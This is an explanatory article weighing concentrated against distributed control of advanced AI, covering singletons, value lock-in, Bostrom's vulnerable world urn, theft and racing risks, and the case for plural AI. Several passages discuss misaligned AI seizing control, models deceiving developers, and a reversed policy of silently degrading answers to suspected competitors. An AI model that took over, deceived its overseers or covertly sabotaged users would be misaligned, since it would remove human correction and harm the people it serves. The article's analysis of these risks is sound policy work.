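# Concentrated or distributed AI power: the risk of permanent values against the difficulty of correcting many AI systems

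## What it means to concentrate or distribute AI power

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how widely control of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) should be shared. If one company, government or AI system has that control, it might make its own values permanent, and nobody outside could correct its mistakes. If many developers and users have capable AI, none of them can easily impose its values on the rest. But more people can then use the technology to do harm, and once a system has spread to thousands of computers, its faults are hard to find and fix, and the system itself is hard to withdraw. Protecting against one danger often makes the other worse. A government that lets only three licensed companies build advanced AI has fewer companies to watch, but it gives those three a great deal of power. A company that publishes its model so that nobody can monopolise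 it can no longer withdraw it.

AI power is concentrated when one AI system or a small group of people controls most advanced AI capability. It is distributed when many independent actors control advanced AI or can use it, and none of them dominates. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. They call a concentration of power "extreme" when AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people severely, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This entrenchment distinguishes extreme concentration from an ordinary monopoly, which courts can break up, and from a government that voters can remove.

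### Basic terms

The extreme case of concentration is the *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It need not be uniform or oppressive. Like a liberal democracy, it could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own goals.

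Bostrom observes that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can use more successful countries as a model. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might keep different societies within it to reduce this hazard, and that a singleton with strong enough surveillance and security technology might last forever.

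*Value lock-in* is an event after which the values held by powerful actors are confined to a much smaller set than before for a very long time. It would also occur without a singleton if a few great powers each froze their own values. Stead and Hobbs note that in the past leaders died and societies changed their minds, whereas values embedded in AI systems could persist through both. Whether anyone could hold values fixed for so long is a separate, technical question.

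Other terms concern what people can do with a particular AI model. A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which developers set by training it on data. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can monitor, update or withdraw the model, so users can lose access abruptly. On 16 June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, noted that Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from the AI company Anthropic, was unavailable, six days after reporting its launch at the top of the rankings. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot change or delete those copies.

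*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. *Correction* means finding a fault in an AI system, fixing it, and updating or withdrawing every copy in use. Even a perfect fix for an open-weight model may not reach every copy, because each person who holds one decides whether to install the fix.

### What there is to concentrate

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed placing AI's rapid advance on a spectrum, from an advance within one organisation in one country to one across many organisations and countries. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, replied that people were using "concentrated" to mean three different things: how few organisations develop the leading models, how few companies run those models and sell access to them, and how few people decide what the models do by setting their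 tasks and adapting them.

AI power can be concentrated at one level and distributed at another. A handful of developers might license their models to hundreds of hosting companies, or a handful of hosts might serve billions of users who each give the AI different instructions. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be right, if one is thinking of the developers and the other of the users.

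A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the three form a chain, because whoever holds the hardware or the software can cut everyone else off. Users therefore have control only for as long as the owners allow it, and the commenter expected the owners to cut others off during a rapid advance. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over its cloud servers, yet it depends on customers' fees and lets customers run much what they like. Contracts and law could protect AI customers as they protect bank depositors. Barnett also conceded that real control might have lain all along with a government able to nationalise the companies.

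The reply is sound for a business that needs its customers, but it is weaker in the case the commenter had in mind, where a developer might gain more by keeping its best AI and its computers for itself than by renting them out.

Barnett also used the distinction to address a common fear about safety, that the world's powerful AI systems will in effect merge into a single agent, with goals that people do not share, and seize control. Barnett argued that this is less plausible where many users direct AI systems towards different ends, even if only a few companies build the systems. But a flaw from a model's training may be present in every copy, even if a million people give those copies different tasks, and their instructions may not correct it. The different models in use, and the different values that developers have trained into them, therefore need to be counted separately from users.

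Power over AI can also be concentrated in hardware, because many competing applications can depend on one chipmaker. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, traces a user's request for a joke through the layers of technology beneath the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT uses a model, GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Governments have authority over companies at every one of these layers, and can use it to license, restrict or take over what the companies do.

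The concentration of AI power can be measured by counting five things: the developers, the owners of computing hardware, the people who may use or modify the models, the different models and values in use, and the holders of political authority. These counts can differ widely. For example, a single developer might publish a model that thousands of firms around the world adapt and run themselves. Or five developers might build their own models but all answer to the same government.

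| What to count | One developer, thousands of adapting firms | Five developers, one government |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the underlying models | One | Five |
| Owners of computing hardware | Thousands, if each firm runs its own copy | Five, if each developer owns its machines |
| Who may use or modify the models | Thousands of firms | Whoever the government permits |
| Different models and values in use | Many variants of one original | Up to five separate designs |
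| Political authority | Every government with some of the firms in its territory | One government |

If a serious fault is found in the first case, it probably affects most of the thousands of variants, since they share an origin. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone adopt it. In the second case, the five teams may not all have made the same mistake, and if they have, the government can order all five models withdrawn at once. It can just as quickly order that all five favour the ruling party. The first arrangement is concentrated in its origin and distributed in its use, while the second has several origins under one authority, so calling either simply "concentrated" would miss its particular danger.

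If the thousands of firms in the first case instead rented access to a hosted model and never held copies, the developer could repair the fault for everyone in a day. It could also cut any of them off, and the commenter's objection to Barnett would then apply in full.

### Where things stood in late 2026

When Barnett wrote in October 2024, AI development looked concentrated and AI service providers seemed to be consolidating, but control over what the systems did was still spread among many users. Two years later, the figures broadly support this description, though the race among the leaders is closer than the word "concentrated" suggests.

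The top developers overtake one another within weeks. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning into one index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the index with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those two companies held the top five places, and Google's best model came next with 50. One day later, a new Google model ranked first with 59, although only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). At the start of September, Google's best model had ranked tenth on an earlier version of the index (Fortune, 2026).

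By mid-November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, and a day later Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google third with 61 points. No company led on every test in the October results, where six models from five developers, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, each came first on at least one of the nine.

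Rankings like these cover only models that outsiders can test. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company with a large private lead could therefore look much like its rivals on a public index.

Ownership of AI hardware has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts different chips into a common unit based on peak speed, which only roughly reflects real performance, and the data do not cover every owner.

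Owning chips is also different from using them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they rely on; OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and from Google, which is one of its closest rivals. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the capacity that could train or run advanced AI therefore went to other uses.

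Even fewer companies compete higher up the supply chain. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes older and simpler chips, was a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A different research firm put it at 75% of revenue in the third quarter, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026).

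Nvidia faces a growing rival in the TPU, Google's AI chip. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But Google was already the largest owner of AI computing capacity, so if Nvidia lost share, the hardware would not necessarily be spread more widely.

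Access to AI is much more widely distributed than development or hardware. Anyone can download models that trail the best public hosted ones by only a few months. On 3 December Raschka put the gap at about three months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon Ergo, while Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average of four months since January. But users still need machines to run these models on. The big cloud companies offer open-weight models as a service alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and anyone who uses that service depends on the same few hardware owners as everyone else.

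The number of models available also overstates the number in wide use. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and far more open-weight developers, but describes adoption of the open models as "brutally concentrated". Modified copies increase the number of models but add little variety if most of them descend from the same few originals. Market shares also don't measure how much models differ in their values, since rival companies may train their models to behave in much the same way.

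Political authority is the most concentrated of all, at least on paper. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners of computing capacity are all American companies. The three developers that led the index in November are also American. The United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 14% to 15%, according to NDTV, which cites an Epoch AI analysis of chip clusters. Legal authority over a company is much weaker than day-to-day control of it, but the late-2026 market is still closer to the case of five developers under one government than the competition between the companies would suggest. Open-weight models are the main exception. The strongest comes from China, and no order from Washington or Beijing can retrieve the copies that people in other countries already hold.

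## The case for keeping the most capable AI in few hands

Some people would keep the most capable AI in few hands from the start because nobody can recall an open-weight model. They argue that if only one or a few organisations hold it, fewer people can cause a catastrophe with it, through malice or error. They also argue that the holders have less reason to rush, thieves have fewer targets, and somebody can switch the system off when it misbehaves. Supporters can hold this view without thinking the few will be unusually wise, because some mistakes would be so harmful that the number of people able to make them may matter more than how careful most of those people are.

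### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and points out that people cannot un-invent a technology.

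The main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imaginary history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long. He would have had to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing, and scientists elsewhere would have found the method themselves. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass. Among millions of people with the means, some would have destroyed a city out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

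Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

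A civilization could be vulnerable in four ways:

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilization | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain by causing, or risking, enormous harm | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
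| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and responsible people go ahead with it by mistake | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Thorough enough domestic policing could in principle deal with malicious individuals. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. But if a single person could release a pathogen that kills billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, and some world authority would have to compel it to do so.

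Policing is even less effective against a first strike, because the governments themselves are the danger. Each has a reason to attack before the other does, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. Bostrom therefore concludes that only global governance strong enough to make states act against their immediate interests could reliably remove dangers of this kind. Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

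One of Bostrom's smaller proposals is to have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. This resembles hosting a model instead of publishing its weights.

The reasoning favours very tight limits on access over moderate ones. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from them by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would need one such person to do its damage or many thousands, so halving a large group is unlikely to leave too few. Halving the number of people with access should help about as little. On this view, a government would reduce the risk much more by confining a dangerous capability to a few vetted laboratories than by cutting its users from two million to one million.

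Bostrom also gives the most direct reply, which is that a world government could turn into the bad singleton he warned of in 2005, and that universal surveillance would help despots put down rebellions. The paper offers no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth these dangers, but some readers have taken it as a call for mass surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the hypothesis, objects that Bostrom calls such surveillance necessary only if something like the pathogen exists. How strongly the hypothesis supports concentrating power therefore depends on how likely it is that the urn holds a black ball.

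### AI developers and the urn

The researchers Davidson and Hadshar considered whether the West should merge its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that this merger, which they call centralization, would do more harm than good. One commenter replied that they had missed an important argument for centralization, which applies Bostrom's urn to AI developers.

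In the commenter's version, each attempt to build an AGI draws a ball from an urn of possible AI systems. Some are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend, and some are not. More projects mean more draws. A misaligned AI would also do more harm than an aligned one would do good, because destroying or extorting people is easier than protecting them. An aligned AI may therefore be unable to stop a misaligned one that arrives three months later. The commenter would have one tightly controlled project draw a ball, inspect it, and use any aligned AI to improve the odds before drawing again. The aim is to run "a 5% misalignment risk as few times as we have to". The argument applies even if nobody is rushing, because ten patient developers would still draw more balls than one.

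The risk of disaster could depend heavily on the number of developers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. Over ten years, the chance of disaster from one developer is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If ten developers run the same risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Illustrative case | Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of at least one disaster in ten years |
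|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten developers, all failures independent | 1% each | 63% |
| Ten developers, half of each one's risk shared by all | 1% each | 42% |
| Ten developers, all failures shared | 1% each | 9.6% |
| One developer with no rivals to scrutinise it | 5% | 40% |

The commenter's argument is strongest when developers' failures are independent. If every developer would make the same mistake in the same year, ten developers are no more likely to have a disaster than one, though the disaster might be worse because no sound system would be left to contain it. Developers borrow one another's methods, so their failures are probably partly correlated.

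Whether concentration reduces risk depends on scrutiny as much as on how independent the developers' risks are. Rivals have the expertise to find faults in a developer's systems and a motive to publicise them. If a lone developer's yearly risk rose to 5% without this scrutiny, it would be about as dangerous as five independent developers at 1% each. Replacing ten independent developers with one reduces the risk unless the remaining developer becomes nearly ten times as dangerous as each of the ten was. If half of each developer's risk is common to all ten, that threshold falls to between five and six times. If all of it is common, any loss of scrutiny makes one developer more dangerous than ten. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real developers, so the example shows only what the answer depends on.

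The calculation also treats one developer's failure as a disaster whatever the others do, which Davidson and Hadshar dispute in their replies. They argue that more projects mean more attempts at solving alignment, and they worry more about a misaligned singleton than about a misaligned system surrounded by powerful aligned ones. One responsible laboratory could share an alignment method, or produce evidence of danger so clear that everyone else had to respond. Davidson and Hadshar would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

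The commenter doubted that companies would share valuable methods with competitors, and later pointed out that people, including the commenter, had switched to more capable models known to lie. One of the two researchers conceded that a single good developer might no longer save the rest once AI could design weapons that could end the world. After further conversations about racing, the same researcher thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long defenders with aligned AI could keep up with attackers.

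### Racing, theft and the power to stop

A developer that spends six months testing a model may lose its lead to one that does not. In a note on AI races, Bostrom describes a leader that must either launch an AI before it is safe or give way to a rival willing to take greater risks. With no rivals, the leader could take its time. Davidson and Hadshar agree that merging western AI projects would reduce racing between western companies, but think regulation could too. They also expect China would respond to a merger by speeding up.

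A merged project might move faster. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, investing $244 billion a year for three years would allow a training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's, about two years ahead of schedule. But a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note expected a single project to slow progress greatly. One of the researchers replied that bureaucracy would be a poor way to gain time because it would also make people less competent at safety work.

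Whether a single national AI project races probably depends more on its purpose than on its size. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Such a project would still race, even though it would have no domestic rivals.

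The argument about theft is stronger. A thief needs to get past only one developer's defences to copy a model's weights. The commenter who applied the urn to AI gives an example, again with invented numbers, in which an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects with different defences, the attacker has to divide the effort and might have only a 33% chance against each, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To be as safe as one project, the three would each have to limit the attacker's chance to about 21%.

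Security at the leading companies was poor when people began to make this argument. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that no company then met the third level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee, let alone a state. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The incentive to spy is clear, though outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

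One researcher expects that the US government could protect two to five projects well, not just one. A single national project would also be a more tempting target, and it might employ more people than the companies it replaced, so more people could leak its secrets. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that even without them the Soviet Union would have had a bomb within another year or two.

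Secrecy of that kind gives defenders a little time, which is sometimes useful. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they told the US government first and will not publish their methods. If anyone could have downloaded those models, criminals might have found the weaknesses before defenders had any warning. But two companies made such discoveries independently within months, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Both companies plan to move their own systems to safer standards by the middle of 2027, which suggests that they don't expect the methods to stay secret for long.

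A single project is also easier to halt. If its researchers saw signs that a model was deceiving them, they could stop and investigate without fear that a competitor would overtake them. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other large AI company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026). That condition is hard to meet when each company is waiting for the others to agree.

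A government with firm control over several companies could stop them all without merging them. The commenter would call that centralization too, since one authority would decide who may train what. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only for a single project that does all the initial training, because only that project would have sole control of the technology. Their distinction is useful because a regulator that can forbid a training run has less power than an organisation that owns the only advanced AI, even if both could order a pause.

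Whoever can stop an AI system can also choose not to. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases, one person makes a decision that could harm millions. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person's consent before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. A single AI project could adopt a similar rule, but this would make the project harder to start and stop quickly, and being able to do so was part of the case for having a single project.

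### Who wants a single project, and why

Advocates of a national project mostly talk about beating China. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, a few months after the commission's recommendation. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had already predicted, in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the American national security state would become heavily involved in AGI development around 2026 or 2027. In late 2026, competing companies were still building the leading American models.

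Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. Training the largest models may soon cost tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states can afford. Belfield therefore expects the alternatives to be giant projects run by technology companies or single nations. An allied project could be more secure, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than either. It would also be feasible to police, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

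Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the computing power required. It also weakens if other developers can catch up quickly. If open-weight models stay as close behind the leading models as they were in late 2026, an allied project would have its newest capabilities to itself for only a few months, unless governments also restricted what everyone else could publish.

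At Davos, Hassabis said he had long hoped for an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. In July he called for something more modest, an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). A standards body could leave every existing developer in business.

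The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the US government to take over the AI companies for a different reason, which is sovereignty. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a handful of untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public cannot see inside their laboratories. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, and would pay the owners nothing. The argument is about whom AI developers answer to and hardly depends on how many developers there are.

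An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, objects that any secret national project would concentrate power, while democracy depends on spreading it out. The objection also applies to Ackerman's plan. Ackerman complains that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would give that state the technology outright, and how democratic the plan is would depend on the government that carries it out.

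The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, rejected the commission's proposal on other grounds. He argued that an AI better than people at research could improve and copy itself, and that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system. If Tegmark is right, almost every ball in the commenter's urn is black, and drawing fewer gives little protection. If the yearly chance of disaster were 50% instead of 1%, a lone developer would have a 99.9% chance of causing one within ten years.

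## The case for spreading AI capability and control widely

A single AI project would be easier to guard and halt, but its owners would be harder to restrain. People who want AI spread widely start from that problem. They make four arguments, often in the same essay: dispersed power is harder to abuse, rivals and outsiders find faults that a developer misses or hides, defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and people who disagree about how to live can try different answers if no single authority decides for everyone. Not all of these are reasons to have many developers, and even fewer are reasons to have open-weight models.

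### Power that is harder to abuse

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk of AI and argues for "plural AI", in which as many people as possible have capable systems. Naam is a computer scientist, clean-energy investor and science-fiction author who spent 13 years at Microsoft. He was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved to the United States when he was three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America.

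In July 2026 Naam contrasted two visions of a safe future. In the first, the most trustworthy people happen to build superintelligent AI first, and everyone's safety depends on whether they designed it flawlessly. In the second, almost everyone has powerful AI and people can check one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the second world, which he compares to the messiness of democracy, but he puts the burden of proof on those who would concentrate AI. He argues that fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while more than a century of history shows what happens when one person or government has too much power.

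That history is good evidence about governments but weaker evidence about AI. Naam's examples of technologies that did harm but improved life overall are the printing press, the internet and mobile phones, none of which lets a few people kill millions. A reader replied by imagining a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". A long run of beneficial technologies does not rule out what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

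Another critic compares a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to dominate everyone else and corrupts those who try to use it for good. Part of the objection is that a project strong enough to take over the world would wrongly deprive every other country, company and person of their say, even if many of them ended up happier. People can legitimately gain influence by persuading others or selling them things, because others can refuse.

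Everyone else would then be at the project's mercy. The critic likens this to having a kind slave master and draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree whenever somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

The critic also argues that most people behave tolerably because they depend on others of roughly equal power, and that power corrupts by removing this dependence. A very powerful project would also attract people who want to control it, and according to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, ruthless people often win contests for control. A more immediate worry in the essay is that rival states might attack pre-emptively if they believed one project was about to take over.

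The critic calls the One Ring argument deliberately one-sided and accepts that a single project might be inevitable, or even the best option available, since many developers may struggle to agree on safety standards. The critic mainly wants whoever chooses a single project to fully appreciate the downsides. Having several projects would ease the concern about concentrated power unless they colluded. Licensing one project's model to many companies would help less, because the project could still cut them off.

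*All Watched Over* (2026) extends the suspicion to AI systems themselves, arguing that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even an AI that its makers consider good. It notes that there were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. In both cases, it argues, people later saw that the protection had not been worth the lost liberty. If that is right, a real danger does not justify every measure against it.

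Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed a similar fear to the podcaster David Senra in August 2026. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…*). Altman worried that people frightened of losing control of AI would give up a lot of liberty for safety, and so bring about the concentration of power he feared. Wheatley read this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who favours more government regulation. Altman has a commercial interest in criticising Anthropic, which is OpenAI's closest rival. OpenAI also keeps its most powerful models closed.

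Altman's later remarks are more favourable to central control. In October he described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) lists them as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the main laboratories, and one company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected dominance by one company, but he said OpenAI could not risk falling behind during negotiations.

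AI may soon be able to improve itself without human help. In December, Altman said that limiting how fast and how far this goes seemed more important than letting everybody use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research (Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He still opposes a monopoly, but he now ranks wide access below limits that some authority would have to enforce.

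### Whether competition would last

Competition restrains a developer only if its customers can leave. An operating system becomes more useful as more people write programs for it, which makes it hard to abandon. Naam's interviewers summarise his view as saying that language models have no such lock-in, so switching costs can stay near zero. A user who dislikes one chatbot's answers can ask another. Naam calls several competing closed developers "substantially better" than one laboratory, and sees open weights as a further improvement.

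Messer (2026) reports in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. But this figure does not measure how much it costs to move a working system from one model to another. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), which says customers still worry about being locked into a single provider.

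Even free switching would not keep the alternatives in business. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

### Rivals and outsiders who find faults

In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but rejects the idea that keeping AI in few hands makes it safe. "Safety is error correction," Konwinski writes. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If researchers can study the most capable AI only by joining one of a few secretive companies, fewer of them will look for its faults.

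Konwinski's main example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski criticizes Anthropic for assuming the decision was its to make. The episode also shows that outsiders can sometimes correct a developer without having a copy of its model, at least once they know what the developer is doing.

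Konwinski's proposed remedy is a research commons, which would use public and philanthropic money to give independent researchers large computers and access to the best models. He says he does not want "openness at all costs" and concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the biggest companies. It might still find faults in their models if they gave its researchers access. Konwinski has a commercial interest in open competition because he co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and Perplexity, an AI search company that signed the July letter.

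Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent, where Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed open systems that anyone could build on without permission. But Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, points out that highly concentrated industries worth trillions of dollars grew on top of open standards such as those for email and the web. Open standards let new companies enter, and some of those companies then became giants.

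The argument about finding faults depends heavily on how many people are looking. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, members of the public who tinker with released models often find problems that the developers' own testers missed. To use invented numbers, if each team of testers has a 2% chance of finding a particular hidden fault, ten teams working independently would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a hundred teams an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Under the same formula, ten developers looked much more dangerous than one, but here larger numbers help. The gain shrinks if all the teams run the same tests.

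Criminals can search for faults too, and a public warning about a fault in an open-weight model also helps anyone who wants to exploit unrepaired copies. So the case for many testers is stronger than the case for giving each of them a permanent copy.

Naam would like AI developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". For example, Google could use its best model to look for deception in one of OpenAI's, and OpenAI could do the same in return. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which some AI systems criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, so that human interests might prevail even if no single system is safe alone.

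A single company could do that with its own models, but rivals also have a motive to publicise what they find. Either arrangement works only if the checker doesn't share the fault it is looking for, and different models often make the same mistakes.

### Better tools for defenders

Attackers need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything they own. Naam therefore calls wide access the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. The companies behind the July letter agree that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to Scott (2026).

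Defensive work is also too spread out for a few laboratories to do alone. In October, Altman discussed serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Nobody had noticed them for some 20 years. He said in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) that models had been getting good at finding such flaws for a while, but people had not yet used them to examine most of the code on the internet.

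Defenders could do much of this work with hosted models, and would keep the head start over attackers that they lose when the weights are published. But some defenders cannot send confidential code to an outside company, and a provider might refuse to serve others. People disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers overall, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

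In the 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argued that society should accelerate technologies that protect people more than they help anyone attack, such as software that is harder to hack or ventilation that removes viruses from the air. Buterin called this approach "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, according to Unchained. The essay responded both to people who wanted to accelerate all technology and to people who wanted to slow AI down.

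Buterin argues that defence and decentralization support each other. If attacking is difficult, small communities can survive without a powerful protector, so they have less reason to accept one. And if power is dispersed, attackers gain less by capturing any one centre.

Defensive accelerationism is an alternative to the surveillance Bostrom describes. A government could fund filters and vaccines that would stop a pathogen spreading, instead of watching everybody who might release one. This fails if no defence against a weapon exists or if the defence arrives too late. Buterin also cautions against relying on military technology, because people who develop a weapon to help Ukraine cannot control who uses it in the next war.

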